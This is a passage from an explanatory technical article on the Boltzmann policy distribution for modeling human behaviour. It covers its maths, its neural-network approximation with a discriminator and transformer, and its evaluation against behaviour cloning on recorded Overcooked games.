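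The example uses deterministic policies, which are the most persistent kind because they always take the same action in a given state. For the BPD with α = 1, the same calculation gives the better action a probability of about 0.57 on the first visit, close to the 0.55 under entropy regularization. The models differ more once the agent has taken the worse action and returned to the same state. The probability of the better action is then still 0.55 under entropy regularization, but it is 0.39 under the BPD with α = 1 and zero under the distribution over deterministic policies.

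Anyone who simulates people with the BPD has to keep this commitment. Averaging all the policies into a single one, which would take the better action with probability 0.73 in Tolpin's example, and drawing each action from that makes no difference on the first visit. But an agent that draws again on every visit gets a second chance after each mistake, so it ends up with the point 84% of the time instead of 73%. Tolpin's agent chooses its actions this way, although his method for inferring the distribution keeps each policy's choices fixed on repeat visits.

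Under the averaged policy, the commuter takes A with probability 0.34 every morning, independently of earlier mornings. The probability of taking A four mornings in a row is then 1.4%, compared with 9% when each commuter draws a policy once and keeps it. Averaging therefore makes errors independent, as they are under Boltzmann rationality. To keep errors persistent, a simulation has to draw one policy for each simulated person and keep it, and a forecast has to update the distribution after each action before averaging.

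### No notion of a similar situation

Laidlaw and Dragan defend their model partly by arguing that people take the same action in the same state and similar actions in similar states. The commuter is an example of the first claim. A short derivation shows that the second doesn't follow from the definition of the BPD.

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state s under policy π, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a sum over states:

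$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)R(s,a)$$

Suppose that the policy has no influence on which states come up, so that $d_\pi(s)$ is the same number d(s) for every policy. Each term in the sum then involves the policy's behavior in only one state. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the base measure is a product over states as well, so

$$\mu(\pi)\exp\{\beta J(\pi)\} = \prod_s \Big[p_s\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\exp\Big\{\beta\, d(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)R(s,a)\Big\}\Big]$$

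Because the density splits into a separate factor for each state, the factors are independent. An observed action multiplies only the factor for the state where it happened, so it provides no information about what the person will do in any other state.

Suppose each morning has a 50% chance of rain, independent of other mornings, and the modeler includes the weather in the state. The commuter's route doesn't affect the weather, so the derivation applies. With the same numbers as before and α = 1, the BPD initially gives A a probability of 0.42 in either weather. After four dry mornings on A, that probability rises to 0.81 for dry mornings but stays at 0.42 for rainy ones. Most people would expect someone who always takes A in dry weather to take it in the rain too.

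Including the date has an even stronger effect, because then no state ever repeats. The probability of A is 0.48 on the first morning and moves toward one half as discounting reduces the stakes, regardless of what the commuter does. Under Boltzmann rationality, by contrast, adding irrelevant details to the state doesn't change the predictions. With the BPD, the modeler's choice of what to put in the state determines which situations count as the same, and therefore largely determines which mistakes the model can carry over.

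In most tasks, a person's actions influence which states they reach, and this links their choices in different states. Suppose route B has a fork where the wrong turn leads to a dead end. Compared with taking B and turning the right way, taking B and turning the wrong way lowers βJ by 2, and taking A lowers it by 1, whatever the policy would have done at the fork. For deterministic policies, the probability that the commuter would turn the right way at the fork starts at 0.73. It rises to 0.88 if the observer sees the commuter take B, because a policy that takes B and then turns the wrong way has a low reward. It falls to 0.50 if the observer sees the commuter take A, because a commuter who always takes A never reaches the fork, so the reward doesn't favor either turn.

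So in the exact BPD, the observer can learn about one action from another only through their joint effect on the return. Two street corners that look alike to a person are no more related than any other two states, unless what the commuter does at one changes how much the choice at the other affects the return. This is a serious limitation, because the chess players' personal patterns also showed up in new positions. The neural network that Laidlaw and Dragan use to approximate the BPD may respond similarly to similar states, but this would come from the network and not from the BPD itself.

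### A fixed policy or a long memory

The BPD models a person as drawing a policy at random and keeping it, but its predictions also fit a different account of how the person acts. Main and Randour (2022) explain in *Different strokes in randomised strategies* that a player can randomize either by choosing a complete plan at random before the game or by choosing each move at random during the game, with probabilities that may depend on everything so far. *Kuhn's theorem*, a game theory result that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953, shows that every strategy of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind, provided that the player never forgets what they have seen and done.

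Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, describe the construction for a finite set of deterministic policies. They needed it for planning when experts disagree about how the world works, where the best solution can be a random choice among several policies. At each step, the construction discards every policy that would have acted differently earlier, then chooses an action with probability equal to the share of the remaining weight held by policies that would take it. The result is a single policy with memory that gives every finite sequence of states, observations and actions the same probability as the original random choice among policies.

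This is the BPD's prediction rule, applied to deterministic policies. The argument works for random policies too. At each step, the rule gives the probability of the history including the new action divided by the probability of the history without it. Multiplying these ratios along a whole trajectory cancels everything in between and leaves

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid h_t, s_t) = \int p(\pi)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, d\pi$$

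Here $h_t$ is the history before time t. The left side describes a person who remembers the past and adjusts their probabilities after every action, while the right side describes someone who drew a policy at the start and never adjusts it.

The urn in which every trip adds a ball of the chosen color is the special case where β is zero. With the reward included, a commuter who forms habits in this way would take A with probability 0.34 on the first morning and 0.54 after one trip on A, with later probabilities given in the α = 1 row of the table. Even perfect predictions from the BPD would therefore show only that past actions are informative in the way the formula describes, not that people have fixed policies.

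The equivalence requires enough memory. With α close to 0, the commuter only has to remember the first morning and repeat it, but with α = 1 the commuter has to keep count of all past trips. Main and Randour find that Kuhn's theorem fails for players with limited memory. Some behavior requires both a random starting point and random actions, so a player who randomizes only the actions can't reproduce it.

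A town where half the commuters take A 30% of the time and the other half take it 70% of the time is an example of this. The right prediction depends on how many more trips a commuter has made on A than on B, and no limited memory can track that number exactly because it can grow forever. But once a commuter has made ten more trips on A than on B, the predicted chance of taking A next is within 0.0001 of 0.7. In practice, an observer with a record of ordinary length would find it very hard to distinguish choices generated by a count that stopped there from the real commuters' choices.

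The roadworks experiment is more promising than watching people for longer. If roadworks force commuters onto route A on the first morning, those with fixed policies drawn from the BPD then take A with probability 0.34. Those who form habits take it with probability 0.54, as long as a forced trip affects them as much as a chosen one.

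## How is the distribution computed and updated from observed actions?

The commuter's policy was a single number, so a short integral gave every prediction. In Overcooked, a policy must assign probabilities to six actions in every arrangement of cooks, ingredients and pots. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore approximate the BPD with a neural network, which they train on simulated play without any human data. To predict a real person's next action, they either estimate which of the network's policies the person is following or use a second network trained on simulated people.

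### Why exact calculation fails

A probability distribution over six actions has five free numbers, because the probabilities must sum to one. A policy for a task with only 100 states therefore has 500 free numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten steps would leave about $10^{500}$ policies to evaluate. There are $6^{100}$, or about $10^{78}$, deterministic policies alone. Boltzmann rationality avoids this problem because its backward recursion uses only the soft values of each state and its actions.

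The BPD can't be computed separately for each state, because cooks' actions influence which states come up. A modeler could instead draw random policies from the base measure and weight each one by exp(βJ), but nearly all of them would be extremely unlikely under the BPD, because a policy with an unrelated random habit in every state will almost never finish a soup.

### One network for all the policies

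Laidlaw and Dragan use a network f with adjustable weights θ. Its inputs are the state s and a *latent vector* z, which is a list of n random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and its outputs are the action probabilities:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = f_\theta(s, z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n)$$

Each value of z gives a different policy, and the resulting distribution over policies is called $q_\theta$. Simulating a person means drawing z once and keeping it for the whole episode, so the person's habits persist.

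They illustrate this with a small grid in which a person walks around an obstacle to an apple tree, picks an apple and carries it back to a basket. Here z consists of two numbers. Neither was assigned a role in advance, but after training, one controlled which way the person went around the obstacle to reach the tree, and the other controlled which way they went around it on the way back.

For Overcooked, z has 1,000 numbers. The network uses the state to compute ten sets of weights, takes ten weighted averages of the numbers in z and passes those to its later layers, because training was slow and unstable when z was fed in directly alongside the other inputs. The network can therefore use different parts of z in different states. Because the same network handles every state, a habit in one state can also carry over to similar states.

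As a simplification, Laidlaw and Dragan give both simulated cooks in the two-player game the same network and the same z, so a policy's return is measured with a copy of itself as the partner. A habit that works well only when the partner shares it will therefore look better in training than it would if the cooks were two different people.

### Return plus variety

Training should bring $q_\theta$ as close as possible to the BPD. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average log ratio between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same:

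$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{BPD}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}\left[\log \frac{q_\theta(\pi)}{p_{\mathrm{BPD}}(\pi)}\right]$$

The BPD's density contains an unknown constant that makes it sum to one, but this constant doesn't depend on θ and drops out. Minimizing the divergence is then the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}[\beta J(\pi)] + \mathcal{H}(q_\theta)$$

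where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the distribution over policies, measured relative to the base measure. The first term rewards policies that earn a lot, and the second rewards variety among them. This differs from the entropy bonus in the maximum-entropy policy, which rewards randomness in each action. A population of completely deterministic policies can still have a lot of variety.

Because of the order of the two distributions in the divergence, the trained network is more likely to miss a plausible habit than to include an implausible one. Suppose going left and going right around an obstacle are equally good habits, and the network learns only the left one. The divergence is then log 2, or 0.69, which a gain of 0.07 in average return would offset when β = 10. If the network instead puts half of its weight on policies to which the BPD gives a total probability of one in a million,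 the divergence is about 6.2. Tolpin cites the same tendency to understate variety in single-trajectory methods as a reason for choosing a different algorithm.

### Replacing the entropy with a classifier

Reinforcement learning can raise the average return, but the entropy of $q_\theta$ can't be computed directly because the network produces policies without their densities. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore write the entropy as a constant minus another divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{base}})$, where $p_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the base measure scaled to sum to one. They can estimate this divergence by drawing samples from both distributions.

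The estimate comes from a *discriminator*, a second network that gives each policy a score d(π). They train it as a classifier, with high scores for policies from $q_\theta$ and low scores for policies from the base distribution. For any one policy, the training loss is

$$q_\theta(\pi)\log\big(1 + e^{-d(\pi)}\big) + p_{\mathrm{base}}(\pi)\log\big(1 + e^{d(\pi)}\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives $e^{d} = q_\theta/p_{\mathrm{base}}$. The best possible score is therefore the log of the ratio between the two densities, and its average over policies from $q_\theta$ is exactly the divergence. Laidlaw and Dragan take this method from Huszár (2017), in *Variational Inference using Implicit Distributions*. The final objective is to choose θ to maximize

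$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}\big[\beta J(\pi) - d(\pi)\big]$$

In the commuter example with α = 1, the BPD's density relative to the flat base measure is proportional to $e^{-2p}$, where p is the chance of taking the slow route A. Once training has succeeded, a perfect discriminator gives "always take B" a score d of 0.84 and "always take A" a score of −1.16. The difference of 2 equals the difference in βJ between the two policies. βJ − d is then the same for every policy, so making any policy more or less common would not improve the network's objective.

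The log ratio depends on θ, but Huszár shows that this dependence can be ignored when computing the gradient at each step. A small change in θ raises the log density of some policies and lowers that of others, and these changes average to zero under $q_\theta$. Training can therefore alternate between updating the policy network with the discriminator held fixed and updating the discriminator.

### The training loop

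In words, each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a latent vector for each episode and run the resulting policies in the simulated task.
2. Draw policies from the base distribution.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates the two groups better.
4. Estimate how each weight in the policy network affects the return, and multiply by β.
5. Work out how each weight affects the discriminator's scores, by tracing the effect back through the discriminator.
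6. Change the weights slightly to raise βJ − d, then start again.

Step 4 uses *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. Many users also add a bonus for random actions, but Laidlaw and Dragan set it to zero, so the variety comes only from the discriminator.

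The table compares their settings for the two tasks.

| Setting | Apple-picking grid | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in z | 2 | 1,000 |
| Weighted averages of z | 4 | 10 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Simulated steps per round | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Rounds | 500 | 500 |

In Overcooked, the experiments usually use these settings with α = 0.2 and 1/β = 0.1. The 500 rounds total 50 million simulated steps for each kitchen layout, or roughly 87 days of continuous play at the usual 400 steps for about a minute. Changing the layout, α or β requires training again.

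The batches are large because each round has to represent a whole population of policies. A batch of 100,000 steps holds 250 games, and so about 250 policies, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would use all of those steps to train one. Laidlaw and Dragan also give the simulated cooks extra reward for useful intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and phase it out during training, usually over 2.5 million steps. They needed 20 million for the BPD because gradient estimates improve the policies more slowly when there are so many of them.

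They also report that training tends to be unstable. It resembles the training of *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which an image generator and a classifier are trained against each other and can fall out of balance. To reduce the instability, they used a setting from GAN training that makes each update depend less on the previous ones. Apart from this and the larger batches, they kept most of the settings from earlier work on Overcooked.

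### Why the discriminator gets only ten actions

A discriminator can't take in an infinitely detailed policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan give it a sequence of ten states with the action taken in each. With longer sequences, it could distinguish the two groups too easily and training became unstable.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, explain why an easy classification task gives bad estimates. A classifier that is almost always right improves very little by learning whether a policy is a million or a billion times more common in one group, but the divergence depends on that difference. They found that estimates usually went wrong once the divergence exceeded about 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. More data hardly helped, and in one of their examples even an exponential increase in samples reduced the error only linearly.

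By a rough calculation, ten actions fall just below this limit. Under the base distribution, each of the six possible actions is equally likely in a new state, so an observed action can contribute at most log 6, or 1.79 nats. Ten actions in ten different states can contribute up to 17.9 nats, and twelve in twelve different states up to 21.5. The calculation ignores differences in which states the policies reach, so its close match with the 20-nat figure may be partly luck.

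Short sequences probably make the penalty for leaving the base distribution too weak. Ten actions can't contain more information about a policy than the policy itself does, so even a perfect discriminator would measure a divergence no larger than the true one. Short sequences also obscure the effect of α. If all ten states are different, a policy from the base distribution produces ten independent, equally likely actions for any α, and only a repeated state can show how consistent the person is. Some information about α evidently remains, because the distributions that Laidlaw and Dragan computed for α = 0.2 and α = 1 differed in the expected direction.

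Rhodes and colleagues proposed building a chain of intermediate distributions between the two groups so that each classifier compares two similar distributions. The estimated ratios are then multiplied together. Their method also works for discrete data such as actions, so it might allow longer sequences here. Density ratios remain hard to estimate when distributions barely overlap. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) lists this as a failure case for a newer method and recommends checking a histogram of the log ratios for extreme values.

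### Updating beliefs about z

After training, the weights θ stay fixed. To predict a real person's next action, an observer finds which values of z fit the person's actions so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of z is proportional to its normal prior times the probability that the policy $f_\theta(\cdot, z)$ gave to each observed action. Because z consists of 1,000 numbers, nobody can calculate this posterior exactly either.

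The first of the two approximations that Laidlaw and Dragan try is *mean-field variational inference*. They treat the posterior as a set of independent normal distributions, one for each number in z, with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$. They then adjust these 2,000 values to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \log f_\theta(a_k \mid s_k, z)\Big] - \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

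The first term favors values of z whose policies would have produced the observed actions. The second keeps the estimate close to the prior until there is enough evidence to move it. To predict the next action, the method draws several values of z from the fitted distributions and averages the resulting action probabilities. Each fit starts from the previous one, and the paper reports that a single small adjustment per time step was enough.

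In the apple-picking grid, a few observed steps shifted the prediction toward the person's usual side of the obstacle. But independent normal distributions can't represent every state of belief. Suppose the evidence shows that both numbers in z are high or both are low. The approximation can only cover one of these possibilities or spread over all four combinations of high and low, two of which the evidence has ruled out. The method is also slow because it requires some fitting after every action.

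### Learning to predict from simulated people

The other approximation predicts actions directly, without computing a posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan draw 50,000 policies from the trained distribution and record one episode of each. They then train a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the current state and everything before it in the episode. When a real person plays, the transformer takes that person's history as input and, with its weights fixed, updates its predictions as the history grows.

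An example shows why this amounts to Bayesian updating. If we draw 50,000 simulated commuters from the BPD with α = 1, about 4,600 of them take route A on the first four mornings, and about 3,600 of those take it again on the fifth. Without estimating anyone's policy, a program that must give one probability for everyone with that history minimizes cross-entropy by predicting 0.79, the same value the integral gave.

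Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proved in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* that if the training examples come from a prior, the average loss equals the average cross-entropy between the exact Bayesian prediction and the network's prediction. A flexible enough network with the lowest possible loss therefore makes the exact prediction. They tested this on Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth curves. Where they could calculate the exact answer, their transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from it. In a harder version where they could not, the transformer came closer to the exact answer than two standard methods and was more than 200 times as fast as the quicker one.

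In Overcooked, hardly any two episodes have the same history, so the transformer has to generalize from similar histories rather than just count as in the commuter example. Giving it the previous state together with the previous action helped, because that makes it easier to connect what a person did with the state they did it in.

*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) helps explain how a transformer can do this kind of calculation. It constructs a transformer, again for Gaussian processes, in which each layer carries out one step of an iterative solution. The error in the predicted mean and variance shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. It also shows that accuracy is harder to maintain when the input contains many more examples than in training, though more layers help. Laidlaw and Dragan's transformer has only three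 layers, but for prediction they set the episode length to about 1,200 steps to match the recorded human games, which should avoid most of this problem.

### An unexplained result with a shorter z

Laidlaw and Dragan also tried a latent vector of 100 numbers instead of 1,000. The mean-field predictions of human play got worse, and so did the results of agents trained to cooperate with policies from the distribution. One would expect both if 100 numbers can't describe enough different habits. But the transformer, trained on episodes from the same reduced distribution, predicted people just as well as before. They then searched directly for values of z that fit the human data and still couldn't match it. They don't know why the transformer still predicted people well, but suggest that it may be good at predicting behavior unlike its training data.

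The mathematics makes this result more puzzling. Under exact Bayesian prediction, the product of the predicted probabilities of all the actions in a game equals the average, over z, of the probability that each policy assigns to the whole sequence. An average can't exceed its largest member, so exact prediction can't have a lower cross-entropy on a game than the value of z that fits that game best. If z was fitted to each game separately, either the search missed the best values or the transformer was not making the exact Bayesian prediction for these people.

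The second possibility is quite plausible. The proof by Müller and colleagues concerns average performance on data drawn from the prior, and the behavior of real cooks isn't drawn from the network's distribution. Training does little to constrain the transformer's output for histories that are very rare in the simulated episodes. Good predictions from the transformer are therefore weaker evidence for the BPD than good predictions from an exact calculation would be.

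### Filling in a policy one state at a time

Tolpin computes a closely related distribution, over deterministic policies only, without a latent vector or a discriminator. He adapts the method in *Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Linderman and colleagues, 2017). Ordinary *sequential Monte Carlo* builds up several candidate solutions, called particles. At each step it extends every particle by a random guess and weights it by how well it is doing, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. On long problems, a single particle would end up with nearly all the weight without this copying. Naesseth and colleagues added a way to learn better guesses, by adjusting the distribution they are drawn from to raise the average log of the method's estimate of the total weight.

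In Tolpin's version, a particle is a partly specified policy that walks through the task. When it reaches a state for the first time, it draws an action from a network $q(a \mid s)$ and stores it. Whenever it comes back to that state, it reuses the stored action. With K actions available, the log weight for a step is

$$\log w = r + \log \frac{1}{K} - \log q(a \mid s)$$

on a first visit, where r is the reward, and simply r on later visits. The last two terms correct for the fact that the network proposes some actions more often than others. A bad stored action therefore costs the particle reward on every return to the state.

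Tolpin also uses the same random outcomes for all particles, so two particles that each take the same action in the same state for the nth time move to the same next state. Otherwise, a particle could gain weight because of a lucky transition rather than a good policy. He tested this in a slippery grid where the shortest path to the goal ran beside a swamp. With shared outcomes, the resulting policy mostly stepped away from the swamp first, whereas with independent outcomes it often took the risky direct path.

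He ran the method with 10 particles for 50,000 passes on four kinds of task: small grids, Blackjack, driving with flat tires and choosing university courses. All four have the separate, recognizable states and finite list of actions that the method needs, since it has to detect when a particle has returned to a state. In the course-planning problem, the method reliably found ways to finish the degree only in the first three instances. In harder instances, the results varied widely between runs, or the student moved through the program at low cost without completing it.

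The scale of the rewards, which plays the role of β, also caused problems. On the easiest instance of the driving problem that he reports, the agent reached its destination 47% of the time with the original rewards and 57% after he divided them by five, and the average return also rose. In the exact distribution over policies, a lower β can't raise the average return, so the improvement points to an error in the approximation. The inference may have become stuck on poor policies, or the error may come from the agent drawing each action separately from the averaged policy.

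Tolpin doesn't update the distribution on a person's behavior. To do that, one could store the person's observed actions in every particle before the simulation continues. But a deterministic policy gives zero probability to anyone who has acted in two different ways in the same state, which real people do all the time. One of the extensions he suggests would help, namely letting a particle occasionally draw a new action when it returns to a state. The Dirichlet base measure supplies a rule for how often. If a person has taken action a on $n_a$ of n earlier visits, the probability of taking it again, before accounting for reward, is

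$$\frac{\alpha + n_a}{K\alpha + n}$$

With six actions and α = 0.2, a particle that had taken the same action ten times in a row would repeat it 91% of the time.

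## How well does it predict people playing Overcooked?

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the BPD on simulated people with known habits and then on recordings of real people playing Overcooked. In both tests, a model uses everything the player has done so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. The main measure is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the actions the player took, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to each of the six actions in Overcooked gives a cross-entropy of log 6, or 1.79.

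### Simulated apple pickers

The first test uses the apple-picking grid. Each simulated person has a usual side for passing the obstacle on the way to the tree and a usual side for the way back. Their consistency is the probability that they take the usual side on each pass, and it ranges from 0.5 (a random choice every time) to 1 (always the usual side).

The BPD predicted the most consistent people especially well, as expected. More surprisingly, it also beat Boltzmann rationality at a consistency of 0.5, where earlier trips give no clue about which side a person will choose next. No model can do better than even odds on that choice, which gives a log loss of log 2, or 0.69, each time. The BPD's advantage comes from the other steps. The simulated people always go straight to the tree and straight back, but Boltzmann rationality keeps giving them some chance of turning around. The BPD adapts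 to a person's earlier actions and gives a higher probability to carrying on.

These small chances add up. If a model gives a 5% chance of turning around at each of ten steps, that adds about 0.51 to the total cross-entropy for the trip, nearly as much as not knowing which side the person will choose. So a model can have a lower cross-entropy even if its predictions don't reflect any preference for one side. We also can't learn much about real people from this test, because Laidlaw and Dragan programmed the simulated people with fixed habits, which the BPD is designed to represent.

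### Three kitchens and 44 games

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked and recorded pairs of people playing it. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivered soup earns 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front of them, or stay put.

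Laidlaw and Dragan used three of the five kitchen layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks share a small space and easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so they have to agree on who does what.

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game lasted about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could have achieved alone. The cutoff was about 11 soups in Cramped Room and eight in each of the other two kitchens. This left 16 games in Cramped Room, 16 in Coordination Ring and 12 in Forced Coordination, which they divided at random into two groups. Laidlaw and Dragan trained their behavior cloning model on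 one group and tested every model on the other.

The test for each kitchen therefore uses only about six to eight games, each with two players. Removing the worst games also helps any model that assumes people play fairly well. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that both the BPD and Boltzmann rationality may fail for someone who plays very badly.

They also had to edit the recordings. In the version of the game they used, a cook has to press a key to start the soup cooking, whereas it used to start by itself. They inserted this action wherever the recorded players would have needed it, so the data include a few actions that nobody took.

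Researchers still use these recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) trains its simulated humans on them. It sets aside 30% of the games for testing, or five each from Cramped Room and Coordination Ring and three from Forced Coordination.

### Predictions of real players

Laidlaw and Dragan compared the BPD with three other models. The behavior cloning model is a small neural network trained to reproduce the actions in the other group of games. The self-play model is a single policy that learned to cook well with a copy of itself. The third is Boltzmann rationality.

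In all three kitchens, self-play and Boltzmann rationality predicted people no better than random guessing. The BPD did nearly as well as behavior cloning when it used the transformer trained on simulated games, but worse with the less flexible mean-field estimate of z.

The self-play result agrees with an earlier one from Carroll and colleagues, who used similar models to predict people playing with AI partners. Self-play models predicted poorly, and behavior cloning did decently. Some probabilities were so close to zero that the calculation broke down, so Carroll and colleagues raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001. This helped the self-play models most, because they most often gave very low probabilities to the actions people took.

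A model that captures how the game works can score as badly as one that gives every action the same chance, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a model always gives one action a 90% chance and each of the other five 2%, its favored action has to be right about 56% of the time to match that score.

The poor result for Boltzmann rationality also depends on β, which Laidlaw and Dragan set to 10 without fitting it to people's actions. At β = 0, Boltzmann rationality chooses actions uniformly at random, so a β fitted to the recordings could never do worse than random guessing on those recordings. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces β with a function of the state, which can represent someone who is careful in some situations and careless in others. This more flexible model might do better still, but the paper's limited preliminary results don't show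 how it would compare with the BPD.

Laidlaw and Dragan also show one example from each kitchen of a player who makes the same poor move each time they return to the same state during a game. The BPD starts to predict that move, while Boltzmann rationality keeps predicting a better one. These real players repeat a mistake as the commuter does in the example, but three selected cases can't show how common such repetition is.

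### Most actions are "stay"

According to an appendix to the paper, most of the actions in the recordings are "stay", meaning the player did nothing. This changes how we should read the main result. The game runs at almost seven steps per second, so many of these steps probably fall between key presses and don't reflect a decision to wait. Carroll and colleagues had also noticed that people play much more slowly than their planning program predicted.

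A model can therefore get a good score without capturing anything about how people cook. Suppose 60% of all actions were "stay". A model that always gave "stay" a 60% chance and each other action an 8% chance would have a cross-entropy of 1.32, well below the 1.79 for giving all six actions equal chances.

Laidlaw and Dragan repeated the comparison after dropping every step at which the player stayed put and removing "stay" from the models' predictions. Boltzmann rationality then predicted people better than before, but it still did worse than behavior cloning and the BPD. Part of its failure in the main test therefore came from not predicting pauses. Pausing usually wastes time, so a model of a nearly optimal cook gives it a low probability. Boltzmann rationality also can't learn from earlier pauses that a particular player is slow.

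The BPD's cross-entropy was similar to that of behavior cloning, but its accuracy was slightly lower once "stay" was excluded. Accuracy is the share of steps at which the model's most likely action was the one the player took. Cross-entropy depends on the probability the model gave to the player's action, so the two measures can disagree. If a model gives the player's action a probability of 45% and another action 50%, its prediction counts as wrong for accuracy, but its cross-entropy on that step is only 0.80. The difference could matter for a robot that prepares for only one next move.

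### Reward and memory

In another experiment, Laidlaw and Dragan removed the reward. They drew thousands of policies directly from the base distribution, which doesn't favor policies that deliver soup, and recorded simulated games played with them. They then trained a transformer on these games, as they had for the BPD. The resulting model can learn a player's habits but has no information about the player's goal.

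On the full recordings, this model rivaled behavior cloning and the BPD in cross-entropy and accuracy. When the "stay" actions were removed from the recordings, it predicted people poorly. Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that it had mostly been predicting that the player would stay put. It probably learned this from the random policies. When α is small, a policy that chooses "stay" in some state will usually choose it again until something else in the kitchen changes, so the simulated games should contain long runs of "stay".

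The table sets these results side by side.

| Model | Knows the reward | Uses the player's past actions | All actions | Without "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No | No | Good | Good |
| BPD with transformer | Yes | Yes | Nearly as good as cloning | Similar cross-entropy to cloning, slightly lower accuracy |
| Boltzmann rationality | Yes | No | No better than guessing | Better, but behind cloning and the BPD |
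| Random policies with transformer | No | Yes | Close to cloning and the BPD | Poor |

The last column is more informative, because the scores on all actions barely separate the BPD from a model that doesn't use the reward. In that column, the models with only the reward or only the player's history did worse than the BPD, which supports the view that a model without human recordings needs both.

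It is less clear that learning each player's habits is why the BPD beats Boltzmann rationality. At the same β, the BPD also penalizes repeated mistakes more heavily, so the two models would make different predictions even before a player has acted. Laidlaw and Dragan could have separated these effects by testing the BPD without updating it, averaging over all its policies at every step, but they don't report this test.

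The paper also varies the concentration α, which sets how consistent the simulated people are, with lower values making them more consistent. With the transformer, α = 0.2 gave better predictions than α = 1 in every kitchen, and the paper presents this as support for its assumption that people are consistent. The result is evidence for that assumption, but the paper compares only two values and doesn't mention leaving out "stay" here. Long runs of "stay" would favor a low α even if players had no lasting habits in how they cook.

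### How much human data does the BPD save?

Laidlaw and Dragan correctly write that the BPD matches imitation learning while using far less data, but the behavior cloning model didn't have much data either. It learned from about eight games each in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring and six in Forced Coordination, which is 18 to 24 minutes of play per kitchen with two players recorded at once. We can't infer from this result how the BPD would compare with a model trained on hundreds of games. More recordings would probably improve the cloned model, but the BPD can't use them in training.

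To make the most of a small dataset, Carroll and colleagues hand-picked the cloned model's input features, such as the distance to the nearest onion and the state of each pot. Laidlaw and Dragan also tested a model cloned from the raw game state and another built with a different imitation method, which trains a policy against a classifier. Both did about as well as the original cloned model or slightly worse.

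On the other hand, they chose when to stop training the cloned model based on how well it played with a copy of itself. That may not be the best stopping point for predicting people, so this choice may have made its predictions worse. Behavior cloning may also be easy to match in Forced Coordination, where cloned models were very poor models of people in Carroll and colleagues' experiments with AI partners.

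*Online behavior cloning* is a fairer comparison in terms of data because, like the BPD, it starts without any human recordings. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a randomly initialized network a little after every step of the game it was predicting. It generally did worse than both the BPD and ordinary behavior cloning, especially when it worked from the raw game state. This network has to learn both how the game works and how the player plays it within three minutes, whereas the BPD has already learned in simulation how the game works.

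Instead of recordings of people, the BPD needs the rules of the game, the reward function and 50 million steps of simulated play for each kitchen. This makes it useful for a new kitchen that nobody has cooked in yet, but a poor choice when the rules are hard to simulate and people are easy to record.

The reward function may also be uncertain, even though the game keeps score, because players may have other goals. When Carroll and colleagues paired people with AI partners, they discarded 41 games because the person wasn't trying to cook, the person didn't act at all, or the recording was incomplete. Many of these people mainly watched the AI or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the game and considers a player who dislikes onions and only ever picks up tomatoes. A model based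 only on the official score would treat this preference as a mistake.

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) used the reward in a different way to reduce the human data needed. They first trained a network by self-play to cook well in many kitchens, then trained it further on human games. Because the network could already make soup, it only had to learn from the human games how people fall short of good play. In tests with simulated humans, this method needed far less data than starting from random weights, and the resulting models also worked in kitchens where they had no human games to train on. Unlike the BPD, the method still needs some recorded human games.

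### Eight models of people building in Minecraft

Three years later, in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared eight human models in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. They recorded five people building houses from a blueprint in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint helped.

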